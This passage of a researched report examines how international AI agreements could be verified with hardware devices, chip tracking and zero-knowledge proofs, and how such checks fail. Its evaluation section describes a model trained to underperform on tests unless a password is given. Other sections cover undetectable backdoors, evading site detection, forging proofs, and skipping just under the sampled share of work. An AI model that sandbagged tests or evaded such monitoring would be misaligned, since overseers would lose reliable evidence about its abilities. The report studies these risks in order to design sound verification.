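Hardware protections also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification, and 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's trusted hardware in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a silicon flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand a well-resourced state. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could sign any statement the verifier wanted to see, and the signature would look genuine.

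### Who made the chip, the sensor and the tap?

Both sides have to worry about who supplied the devices, as with the detectors in a warhead inspection. Baker and colleagues recommend one simple, open design for all parties. The host would scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The verifier would use tamper-evident enclosures and read the records at the site, under the host's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

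This is much easier for an electricity meter than for an AI chip. To check a modern chip against its published design, engineers have to strip away up to 100 layers and image each one under an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. If someone had altered 1 per cent of a batch, inspectors would again need to test about 300 chips under the sampling rule. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $9 million, before any laboratory work. A chip that matches its design could still have a back door in the design itself.

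*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides could trust. The post gives little support for this, but the difficulty is plausible.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, describes a design meant to avoid the need for a shared chip. It separates the fast hardware that re-runs work from very simple devices that only hash, compare and control what leaves the room. To apply this, each state could build its own hashing device and connect it to the same cable. If the two hashes always match, neither device has altered the record. An ordinary hash also leaves no room for a hidden message, because the host can compute it independently and confirm that exactly those bits leave the building. Guards and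 inspections would still be needed to ensure that no other cable bypasses the devices.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes placing a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, on the path that data takes into and out of it, so the verifier would not have to trust how the AI chip works internally. The verifier would still have to trust the guarantee processor and its tamper-proof enclosure, but that processor could be far simpler than an AI chip.

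### Looking for hidden data centres

Large AI sites are hard to conceal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and gives off distinctive heat. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, customs records and large payments as other possible clues. They also list ways to evade detection, such as building underground, pumping waste heat into a large body of water, or placing the site inside a power plant.

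A cluster large enough to break a rule could easily go unnoticed in heat and electricity records. On the assumptions of the earlier example, about 4,300 chips could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 3 megawatts, as much as many factories use.

Scher and Thiergart therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves the factory and later check a random sample. Chips could also report their own location. A server would send the chip a challenge and time the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that whatever signed it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. But if the owner has extracted the chip's key, another machine could answer in its place. Another problem is that inspectors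 would have to trace chips sold before an agreement.

Cheaters could also combine hidden and declared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a state that develops forbidden training methods on a small secret cluster and then uses them in a large run on monitored chips. Inspectors who can review the large run's code might recognise the new method, but a proof that covers only the number of operations would not reveal it.

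### What could be ready first

| Approach | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| New chips made specially for verification | 6 to 10 years, according to the training blueprint |
| Counters built into AI chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years until enough chips have them, in an estimate cited by Ansari |
| A guarantee processor added to existing chips | Less than 2 years to design and test, according to Scher and Thiergart, plus installation |
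| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Immediately, if governments allow access |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Little preparation |

Ansari points out that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. He also warns that they depend on a few firms making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last much longer than the tools would take to develop. The cheaper devices might be ready in time, though none of these estimates includes the time needed to negotiate who may install them.

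The success of methods that rely on people would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a group of 20. A state that expects whistleblowers would keep the group small and choose loyal people, so each person's chance of reporting would be below 1 per cent and would not be independent of the others'.

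Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send many employees, one at a time, to an office that the verifier runs, so that someone with something to report would not stand out. The verifier could also show employees the developer's declarations about their own work and ask whether they are true. These interviews could expose hidden computing that no sensor had recorded. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a company is training, but people will still have to build and maintain the data centre.

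## Which rules can be written as statements that a proof can check?

A proof checker only accepts or rejects one exact statement, so the parties have to write down beforehand everything they want it to check, whereas an interview can reveal a violation that nobody thought to ask about.

That statement is the specification, and it can differ from the rule's purpose. Suppose governments want to stop AI from helping terrorists make a pathogen, and they agree that no public model may score 60 per cent or more on a certain biology test. A developer may be able to prove that its model scored 55 per cent, but it cannot prove in the same way that the model is useless to a terrorist. Baker and colleagues study how to check a technical rule, such as a cap on operations or on a test score, but leave open which technical rules would reduce the risk.

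### Serving only an approved model

The statement for this rule is short:

*The weights behind the commitment C produce the reply y from the prompt p, and C is on the list of approved models.*

It concerns a single run of a known program, and FlashProve can already prove the first half for a large model. In the conference slides *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues explain why such a proof is useful even when an auditor has examined the model. In finance, everyone sees the balance sheet that the auditor certified. Users of an AI system see only its answers, and without a proof they cannot tell whether those answers came from the model the auditor certified.

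Even this rule requires a decision about what counts as the same model. Changing one weight in 400 billion produces a new commitment, so a developer that repairs a small fault would need a new approval. If the agreement exempts small changes, it has to define "small", and a short round of fine-tuning can change what a model will do while leaving most weights unchanged. The statement also doesn't cover the company's own instructions to the model, the tools the company connects to it, or any replies the company keeps out of the log.

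### Staying under a computing limit

*The weights behind C result from the committed training procedure and data, and that procedure takes at most L operations.*

A limit on training operations is easy to write as a statement, but nobody can yet prove compliance with it for a large model. The difficulty is deciding what to count. A developer could train a large model, have it write training text for a smaller one, and report only the operations that trained the smaller one. The limit also has to state the numerical precision, because an operation on 8-bit numbers takes less hardware than one on 32-bit numbers. The parties can settle these points with definitions, but each definition adds something that the developer has to prove.

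A limit on computation, however carefully defined, restricts ability less as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations when the parties sign would take 10^25 three years later, and so would fit within a limit of 10^25. If the computation halves every six months, this takes a year and a half.

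The agreement could lower the limit on a schedule, such as *L*(*t*) = *L*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the time since signing and *h* is the time the limit takes to halve. A proof checker can apply this formula, but nobody knows the right *h* in advance, and it may differ between writing software and designing molecules. A limit that falls too slowly misses dangerous models, and one that falls too fast covers ordinary businesses.

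As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a run of any fixed size, so inspectors have more companies to watch. Baker and colleagues define large-scale development as work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, because consumer devices may someday have the computing power of today's industrial hardware. This definition adjusts for better hardware but not for better algorithms, and someone has to decide each year which chips are high-end.

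A computing limit is more useful as a trigger for testing than as a measure of danger. One of the example rules that Baker and colleagues list would require developers to test their models at regular intervals of training computation. Under that rule, an outdated interval would lead to too many or too few tests, but it wouldn't by itself clear a dangerous model as safe.

### Training only on data that passed a filter

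*Every item in the dataset behind the Merkle root R passes the filter F, and the weights behind C result from training on that dataset.*

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, which can prove both halves of this for small models. Its audits follow a proof of training, in which the developer takes the order of the data from a public source of random numbers so that it cannot pick an order that suits it.

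The largest model they used was MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Each proof was 9 kilobytes and took about 10 milliseconds to check. Training in whole-number arithmetic lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on three sets of images. They estimated the price of several audits from cloud computing rates.

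| Audit | What the developer proves | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, 1,020 flower images | No training image closely resembles the rights holder's image | $108 |
| Demographics, priced on the same images | Summary statistics about who or what appears in the data | $108 |
| Censorship, film recommendations | How high an item ranks, to within 5 or 1 percentage points | $0.42 or $10.59 |
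| Counterfactual, film recommendations | How the recommendations change if the inputs change, which means training twice | $8,456 |

The copyright audit is the closest to a filter for dangerous material, and costs about ten cents an image. A training run the size of Llama 3.1's largest would use about 16 trillion tokens, or 16 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Checking them all at ten cents each would cost $1.6 billion. A simple word filter would cost far less per document, but with a more elaborate filter the verifier would have to check only a sample.

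The verifier also has to trust the filter. A filter that looks for the word "anthrax" would remove newspaper articles about the letters mailed in 2001 but pass a laboratory paper that uses only the bacterium's Latin name. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also acknowledge that their system does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the data to change what the model learns. Even if every item passes the filter, the items together could teach the model something forbidden.

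Baker and colleagues think the methods they survey could check a rule covering 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but might not be able to check one covering all of it, because a developer could break that rule with very little computing.

### Scoring below a threshold on a test

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can publish a test score that others can check without the weights. The developer runs the model on the test, proves that the model produced each answer, and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights. Anyone can then add up the score. Proofs of later replies can use the same hash to show that the model in use is the one that was tested.

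They built this for many kinds of model, all of them small.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Size of the file the prover needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

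The language model has fewer parameters than the image generator but was the slowest, partly because it performs about four times as many operations. Each output of nanoGPT is a single token, so a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take one machine about 32 days.

Newer systems are much faster. At FlashProve's measured speed, one H100 could prove 1,000 answers from a 400-billion-parameter model in about 2.6 hours, and the proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes. The method of Liang and colleagues proves the score of a text that the verifier supplies, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than tests in which the model has to write something.

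### A test of 1,000 questions

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions about handling pathogens, each with four possible answers, and the limit is 600 correct answers. The developer commits to its weights, and then the verifier sends the questions *q*₁ to *q*₁₀₀₀ and the answer key *k*₁ to *k*₁₀₀₀. The model gets 412 right, and the developer proves this statement:

*There are weights w and a random number r such that C = H(w, r), and M(w, qᵢ) = kᵢ for fewer than 600 of the 1,000 questions.*

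The verifier can now be almost certain that the committed model answered fewer than 600 of these questions correctly under the conditions that *M* fixes. A developer that published all the individual proofs would reveal every answer, which others could use to train a copy of the model. To hide the answers, the developer can make a further proof that combines the others and shows only the result, though South and colleagues note that this takes more computing.

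The questions may be dangerous to publish too. South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could keep its questions private and publish only a hash of them. But the developer will see the questions, because it has to run the model on them to generate the proof. The verifier needs new questions for the next model, because the developer could train that model on the old ones.

The proof does not show that the questions measure the danger. A model might know textbook facts about pathogens but be no help in a laboratory, or fail the textbook questions but be good at finding out why an experiment went wrong. Someone also has to justify the figure of 600. Liang and colleagues note that choosing an acceptable range of scores for a new task requires separate calibration data.

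The proof also doesn't show that the model answered as well as it could. A developer could train the model to answer such questions wrongly unless the prompt contains a password. A very low score would reveal this. Guessing gets about 250 questions right, give or take 14, so a model that gets only 100 right must be able to identify many of the right answers to avoid them. A developer could prevent this by aiming for a score of about 400. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) notes that Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to detect a laboratory test and change their performance. Committing to the engine would not have revealed this, because Volkswagen used the same engine in the laboratory and on the road.

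Finally, the score measures how well the model does when used in one way. If the model solves a laboratory problem in 10 per cent of attempts, someone who can recognise a right answer has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one in 22 attempts. The model may also do better with a search engine, different instructions or more training.

The parties can put some of these conditions into the statement. For example, the verifier could choose a small set of biology texts and require the developer to fine-tune a copy of the model on them, prove the fine-tuning, and then prove the fine-tuned model's score. VeriLoRA is already fast enough for this with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuning might reveal abilities that the developer trained the model to hide, but the proof would cover only that one fine-tuning run.

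Tests with written answers also need a grader. If the grader is another AI model, a proof can show that the grader ran correctly, but not that it graded well. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) reports a pilot study in which language models used as graders changed some of their scores when the test was no longer blind. The paper proposes keeping graders blind until they have committed to their scores.

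### "The model is safe"

The broadest rule might look like this:

*For every prompt p, the weights behind C give a reply that is not harmful.*

Nobody has a formula for "not harmful". Even if one existed, the developer could not check every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The developer could prove that the replies to 300 random prompts were harmless, which would be good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of prompts drawn the same way lead to harm. But that evidence would not cover prompts chosen by people trying to misuse the model.

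Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that models can have hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering the application. The company can then sell customers a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

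Under one part of the theorem, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. No efficient algorithm without the backdoor's key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This result applies to inspectors who can query the model but cannot look inside it, and it assumes that digital signatures are secure.

The other part covers inspectors who also have the weights and the training data. For certain simple networks, no efficient algorithm can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one, if some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether undetectable backdoors are also possible with other popular training methods, so the result does not settle the matter for large language models.

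The theorem limits what anyone can learn by testing a finished model. A verifier might learn more from evidence about how the developer trained the model, but a proof of training can also miss the backdoor. In the construction that hides it from inspectors with full access, the trainer follows the prescribed method, uses the prescribed data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The statement to be proved must therefore also cover those numbers. The verifier could supply them, the developer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them together, provided at least one is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues add that these measures help only when the other party just supplies computing power. If it also designs the training, as an AI developer does, the problem is considerably harder.

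### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their method comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers, discarding multiples of some large *n*, gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. All three calculations are correct about 61 per cent of the time, because 0.85³ is about 0.61. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of error shrinks rapidly.

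The random number spreads each question over ordinary inputs, so a fault planted at one particular *x* has little effect, and the user does not have to look for it. The paper applies this idea to models and proves that the method removes backdoors if the true answers follow, or nearly follow, certain simple patterns, such as a linear function of the inputs. Its only assumptions about the model are ones the user can check directly.

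The paper also shows that no such defence can work for every kind of data. The right answers to chemistry questions have no obvious simple pattern, so the method does not yet help with a chatbot. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work for real models.

Simpler remedies have known weaknesses. The 2022 paper shows that some backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. Backdoors planted by poisoning the training data may be easier to find, because the 2022 paper predicts that they will leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies these backdoors.

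### Rules that reveal the architecture

Most of these statements include *M*, the program that turns weights and a prompt into a reply. *M* is public in ZkAudit, FlashProve and the system that Liang and colleagues describe. The proofs from South and colleagues reveal at least the general type of model. The team thinks future versions could hide details such as the number of layers, but the proofs would be larger.

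Hiding *M* completely would protect the design from a rival, but the developer could then write a program that recognises the test questions and answers them at random. The weights would still be real and the proof would still be valid.

The parties might compromise by publishing a list of permitted building blocks, such as matrix multiplication and a few standard functions, and a maximum size. The developer would prove that its secret program uses only those blocks and stays within that size. To hide the true number of layers, the developer would have to pad every proof to the maximum, so a model with 100 layers under a maximum of 200 would take roughly twice as long to prove. The proof would rule out the crude trick, but not a model that learned in training to fail the test.

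### Turning legal duties into formulas

Scaramuzza and colleagues want to make such proofs a routine part of how companies build and run AI models, so that companies could show regulators they comply without disclosing their data or models. They distinguish technical audits, which measure things like accuracy, from legal audits, which assess compliance with regulations, and ethical audits, which use voluntary principles. Legal auditors usually rely on technical evidence, and proofs could supply some of it.

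Some legal duties are easy to write as statements that a proof can check. Garg and colleagues list a common requirement in AI regulation that a company use the same algorithm for everyone and be able to reproduce its decisions. Commitments and proofs of inference closely fit this requirement. They also list a duty to use high-quality data, but note that its technical details are unspecified. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A company could prove that an employee digitally signed every decision in its log, but not that the employee considered any of them.

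Choosing a formula for fairness can itself be a legal judgement. Allen and colleagues describe Confidential-PROFITT, a system that proves that a developer trained a decision tree under stated fairness constraints. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in one group and 40 in the other would repay a loan. A model that approves exactly those people makes no errors, but it approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. It satisfies a rule requiring equal error rates and violates one requiring equal approval rates. A proof can establish either result, but a legislature or a court has to decide which rule defines "fair".

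Another objection to formal rules is that legislators often choose broad terms on purpose, because they cannot foresee every case and want courts to be able to judge new ones. An exact rule is also easier to evade. For example, a developer can comply with a limit of 10^25 operations by training a model with 9.9 × 10^24.

Supporters of formal rules can answer that people still exercise judgement, but earlier and in the open. Experts argue about the test and the threshold before any particular model is judged, and the proof checker then applies the result to every party alike. One of Baker and colleagues' example rules would halt further development of a model "while it would pose unmanageable security risks". They translate this into a ban on creating a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history. The second version is closer to something a program could check, but people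 still have to decide which risks are unmanageable and which histories are suspect.

The texts that governments and companies have signed so far mostly contain broad rules. A proof checker could not apply phrases such as "robust internal controls" or "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", though an AI verifier might try. An agreement could use proofs to check exact rules and a panel of people to judge broad ones. It would then have to specify whether the proofs or the panel takes precedence when a model passes every proof but the panel still considers it dangerous.

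## How can a proof system accept a false claim?

Even when the parties have agreed on the right statement to prove, the proof checker can accept a false claim if anything its soundness depends on is flawed, from the mathematical assumptions to the code. The published odds of accepting a false claim, such as one in 2^100, assume that there is no such flaw. A developer that found one might be able to forge as many proofs as it liked.

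### Problems that have to stay hard

A developer that could find two inputs with the same hash might open one commitment to two different models, showing a harmless one to inspectors and serving another to customers. SHA-1, once a widely used standard, failed in this way. Cryptographers published a theoretical attack in 2005, and researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017, so users had twelve years' warning to change to a stronger function. FlashProve uses BLAKE2b, a hash function from 2012, according to *Sable* (2026), which describes another system for proving inference.

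A developer with a large quantum computer could forge proofs built on elliptic curves. A computer built in 2040 could not have been used to forge a proof that an inspector checked in 2027, but anyone who first received that proof in 2040 would need a trustworthy record of when it was made.

A rival could also store a proof from 2027 and try to extract the weights in 2040. Many elliptic-curve proofs are safe against this because no amount of computing can recover the secret values from them. Quantum computers weaken hash functions less. The best known quantum search takes roughly the square root of the usual number of attempts, so finding an input that gives a particular 256-bit hash would still take about 2^128 steps.

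### How many entries the checker must open

To save work, the proof checker for a hash-based proof mixes many encoded lists using random multipliers and samples only the mixture. Errors in the separate lists could cancel in the mixture, so designers need a theorem showing that this almost never happens.

By the sampling rule, *m* openings miss every error with probability (1 − δ)^*m*, where δ is the share of the mixture's entries that are wrong. The theorems guarantee that errors almost never cancel only up to a certain δ, but many designers relied on a conjecture that this holds for any δ up to a theoretical limit. The table shows the difference this makes for a list twice as long as the data, with a target of one in 2^100.

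| Basis | δ | Chance that one opening misses | Openings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven, simplest case | 25% | 75% | 241 |
| Proven, with a larger field | 29% | 71% | 200 |
| Conjecture | 50% | 50% | 100 |

In November 2025, several groups, including Benjamin Diamond with Angus Gruen and Elizabeth Crites with Alistair Stewart, showed that the strongest forms of the conjecture are false very close to the limit. The results did not lead to a forged proof for any system in use, and weaker forms may still hold. However, for a system with 100 openings, the proven bound on the chance of accepting a false claim is only about one in three trillion in the simplest case. That is too weak when a prover can retry in private, so the system's safety depends on the forms of the conjecture that have not been disproved. Opening more entries fixes this but makes the proof larger.

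A state should therefore ask which assumption a security figure depends on. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system whose proof about the committed weights avoids this assumption. noze points out that Attestable claims 100 bits of security, meaning that forging a proof would take about 2^100 operations, but has not published a soundness analysis.

### When the hash is too predictable

Cryptographers had long known that the Fiat–Shamir transform can let a false claim through because a real hash is not truly random, but they had designed the known examples to fail. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found the problem in a standard protocol based on GKR. For any choice of hash function, they could write a program for which a false output passes the check. Given any program and any output, they could also write a second program that behaves identically to the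 first on every input but for which they could "prove" that output.

Testing a program's behaviour is therefore not enough, and this is another reason not to let a developer keep the program *M* secret. One remedy is to use a hash function that takes more successive steps to compute than the protocol allows in a program. The parties can also write *M* together.

A more common mistake is to leave part of the prover's claim out of the hash that produces the challenge. The prover can then change that part after seeing the challenge. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits reported this flaw in several independent libraries and named it Frozen Heart. The fix takes a few lines of code. One source of the error was a published paper whose recommended hash left out a value. If each state wrote its own proof checker but followed that paper, every checker would have the same flaw.

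A proof must also check more when a provider can make more private attempts. Song's system samples parts of the computation and aims to catch a provider if at least half of the work, measured by the compute it takes, is wrong. Each sample misses this at most half the time, so 105 samples all miss it with probability at most 1 in 2^105. Song allows for 2^64 private attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds is at most about 1 in 2^41. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in all.

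However, a provider that always skips 49 per cent of the work passes every time. Song chose the threshold of one half to catch the usual ways of saving money, such as sending requests to a cheaper model. A government trying to hide something might be content to skip less than half of the work. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

### The flaw in Zcash's setup

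When a proof system needs a trusted setup, many people usually generate the secret number together in a ceremony designed so that a forger would need every participant's share. A state that takes part and destroys its own share does not have to trust the others.

The cryptocurrency Zcash, which uses zkSNARKs to keep payments private, held such a ceremony before its launch in 2016. Electric Coin Company (2019), the developer of Zcash, disclosed that the setup procedure in the 2014 paper behind Zcash's proof system was flawed because it produced extra numbers the prover did not need. Anyone who had them could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another and create counterfeit coins. Zcash's software left those numbers out, but they were in the ceremony's public transcript.

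The 2014 scheme had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on its similarity to an earlier one. A Microsoft researcher found a different mistake in the paper in 2015, and the Zcash Company's own attempt at a proof did not reveal the flaw. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash Company, noticed it on 1 March 2018. Two other published schemes and some independent software had the same flaw.

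Only four people knew about the flaw for the next eight months. They removed the transcript from public view, claimed someone had deleted it by accident, and hid the repair in an upgrade the company had already planned for October. The upgrade introduced a new setup and a new proof system with several independent security proofs. The company found no sign that anyone had made counterfeit coins.

Rival states could hardly repair a shared system this way. To get such a flaw fixed, the government that found it would have to either reveal it, which would let the other side cheat until the repair, or ask for a change without explaining why. It might instead keep the flaw secret for its own use. Systems built only on hash functions need no secret setup, which is a good reason to prefer them for an agreement.

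### An equation that nobody wrote

Ordinary tests rarely reveal a missing equation, because an honest prover fills in the right value anyway. In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) studied 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK software and found that missing equations were the most common kind.

Orchard, Zcash's newest system for private payments, had such a flaw from May 2022 until June 2026. A long calculation was supposed to start from a particular value. According to the developers' account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the equations kept the starting value constant throughout the calculation but never required it to be the correct one. A dishonest user could have spent the same coins twice. The security advisory *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (OSV, 2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

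In a proof of inference, the same mistake would be to use one set of weights throughout a layer without tying them to the commitment. A developer could then use any weights in that layer, and the proof would still pass.

A Zcash organisation had hired Taylor Hornby to look for flaws, and he found this one on 29 May 2026. *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The developers note that a new generation of AI tools had come out the day before. They first had the network switch Orchard off, because a direct repair would have revealed where the flaw was. The corrected equations took effect on 3 June, after about a day without Orchard payments.

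The developers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. Zcash has a check called the turnstile, which counts the coins that enter and leave each private pool so that nobody can take out more than people have put in. But counterfeit coins that stayed in the pool would not affect the count. SC Media's *AI helps uncover critical 4-year-old Zcash vulnerability* (2026) concludes that nobody can be certain the flaw went unused, because Orchard hides the payments. A commenter on Schneier's post disagreed, citing a planned upgrade that would let anyone check the supply. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* covers one such proposal.

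An inspectorate that discovered a missing equation would face the same uncertainty about every proof it had already accepted. It could ask the developer for new proofs under the corrected equations. The developer could generate new proofs for replies from its log, if it still had the log and the weights. For training, it would probably have to repeat much of the run, because the blueprint lets it delete its saved weights after each window of 100 steps. Accounting for chip time could not identify a forged proof, but it would limit how much computing a developer could conceal with one.

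Both sides can use AI tools to find such flaws. Hornby reported the flaw, as his employers had hired him to do, but an intelligence agency that found one in a rival's proof system might keep it secret.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

One response to these failures is to have a computer check the security proofs. In Lean, a proof assistant, people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the kernel rejects an invalid proof even if the tools that helped people find it have bugs. If the kernel itself has a bug, a second kernel written by somebody else may expose it. Lean (2026) therefore recommends comparing independent kernels, and each state could write its own kernel.

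The team's handwritten proof missed the 2014 flaw in Zcash's setup. Lean could have helped, because it would not have accepted a proof that the setup was secure against an attacker who had the ceremony's transcript. If the theorem had left out the transcript, Lean might well have accepted a proof, and the flaw would have remained.

Lean can also reveal missing equations. The Ethereum Foundation describes a project that used Lean to check the equations of SP1, a zkVM, against the official RISC-V specification for all 62 instructions in the core. The Foundation notes that "soundness" describes the result more accurately than "correctness", meaning that the equations admit no wrong result, but an honest prover might still be unable to prove a right one.

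FlashProve has several parts, and the evidence for each is different, according to Help Net Security and *Sable*.

| Part of FlashProve | Evidence that it is right |
|---|---|
| The protocol | Lean proofs of completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge |
| The slow proof checker, written in Lean | A Lean proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers |
| The fast proof checker, written in C++ | It agreed with the slow one on every test proof |
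| The prover | Tests and ordinary code review |
| The match between the paper, the Lean protocol and the code | People have to read and compare them |

The weak point for soundness is the fast proof checker, which an inspectorate would probably use every day. A cheat would look for the kind of file that the tests did not include. The inspectorate could rerun a random sample of proofs, and any disputed ones, through the slow checker. The slow checker also relies on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, to turn it into a runnable program.

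A bug in the prover cannot make a sound checker accept a false claim. But it could produce proofs that leak information about the weights, so the developer has more reason than the inspectorate to worry about prover bugs.

Even a perfect proof checker can accept a false claim if its inputs are wrong. Ticong points out that customers must get the model's commitment from a trusted party that vouches for its identity. If the developer can supply a different commitment with each proof, every check may pass even though the model has changed. The proof also covers only the parts of a reply that the user selects for checking.

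Lean proofs still rest on assumptions, and no theorem rules out a shortcut through BLAKE2b. Song's paper handles this well by labelling each claim as proved in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open. It has 696 declarations in Lean, but the zero-knowledge argument for its newest prover is still open.

### Reading the theorem

Claude produced FlashProve's improvements, according to ENTER.CO's *FlashProve*. Infobae reports that Anthropic therefore included statements that people can audit. A Chinese inspector might well question a security proof that an American company's AI helped to write.

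The kernel checks every step of a proof, so it makes no difference who wrote the steps. In August 2026 Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to about 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude worked largely on its own for eleven days, and the humans involved wrote no mathematics. People can trust the result without reading the proof, because the kernel has checked it and the theorem's statement fits on one line.

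Theorems about a cryptographic protocol are much longer. They need definitions of a prover, a verifier, a cheat and a simulator, and a mistake in any of these can make a theorem true but useless. Succinct, the company behind SP1, ran into this problem when it used Claude to formalise VEIL, a method for adding zero-knowledge to hash-based proofs. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) is the company's account of the work. VEIL relied on about 30 pages of new arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Claude wrote the Lean proofs largely on its own, and people spent one to two times as long on the whole effort as on writing the paper, compared with the usual factor of ten.

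The work exposed an error in the paper, which claimed that one of its protocols hid the secret perfectly from an honest verifier. The protocol left a tiny statistical difference, but Dalal considers this harmless in practice.

Claude's definitions also contained errors, which Lean could not detect. In some places Claude reversed the order of "for every" and "there is". "For every lock there is a key that opens it" is a very different claim from "there is a key that opens every lock". Claude also defined cheating provers that had less information than a real cheat would have at that point in the protocol. A theorem about such weak opponents can be valid and still offer little protection. Succinct's team found most of these problems only after building a tool that showed the Lean code beside the English text. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions by hand.

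Dalal never caught Claude taking shortcuts that would compromise the result, such as adding unproved assumptions. A rival government would want stronger evidence, and some tools can provide it. One tool on Reservoir, Lean's package index, separately rechecks submitted proofs to guard against added axioms and code that tampers with Lean's environment. Axiom, which also uses AI to write Lean proofs, has a separate program check that the AI has not altered the theorem. People still need to confirm that the theorem expresses what they meant.

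So the AI system does not have to be trustworthy, but somebody has to read the definitions, which Dalal says can take up a thousand lines for a full protocol. Each government's own cryptographers could manage that. They could also write their own definitions without looking at the other side's, then ask any AI system for a Lean proof that the two versions are equivalent. If none exists, the definitions differ somewhere, and the cryptographers can look for where. Two teams that learned from the same faulty paper could still make the same mistake.

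## Can proofs take the place of an AI verifier that nobody can yet trust?

People can rely on an AI system's Lean proofs without trusting the system, which might help with a basic difficulty of AI inspectors. If two states need an AI system to check each other's AI, they first need a way to check that system, and using another AI system for this raises the same problem again. A proof checker could avoid the problem because it is short enough for people to read.

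Whether proofs can take the place of an AI verifier depends on the AI system's job. The system could write proofs for a simple program to check. It could judge evidence, with a zero-knowledge proof that the verdict came from the agreed model. Or it could replace cryptography by reading both sides' secrets and releasing only an answer.

### An AI system that writes proofs

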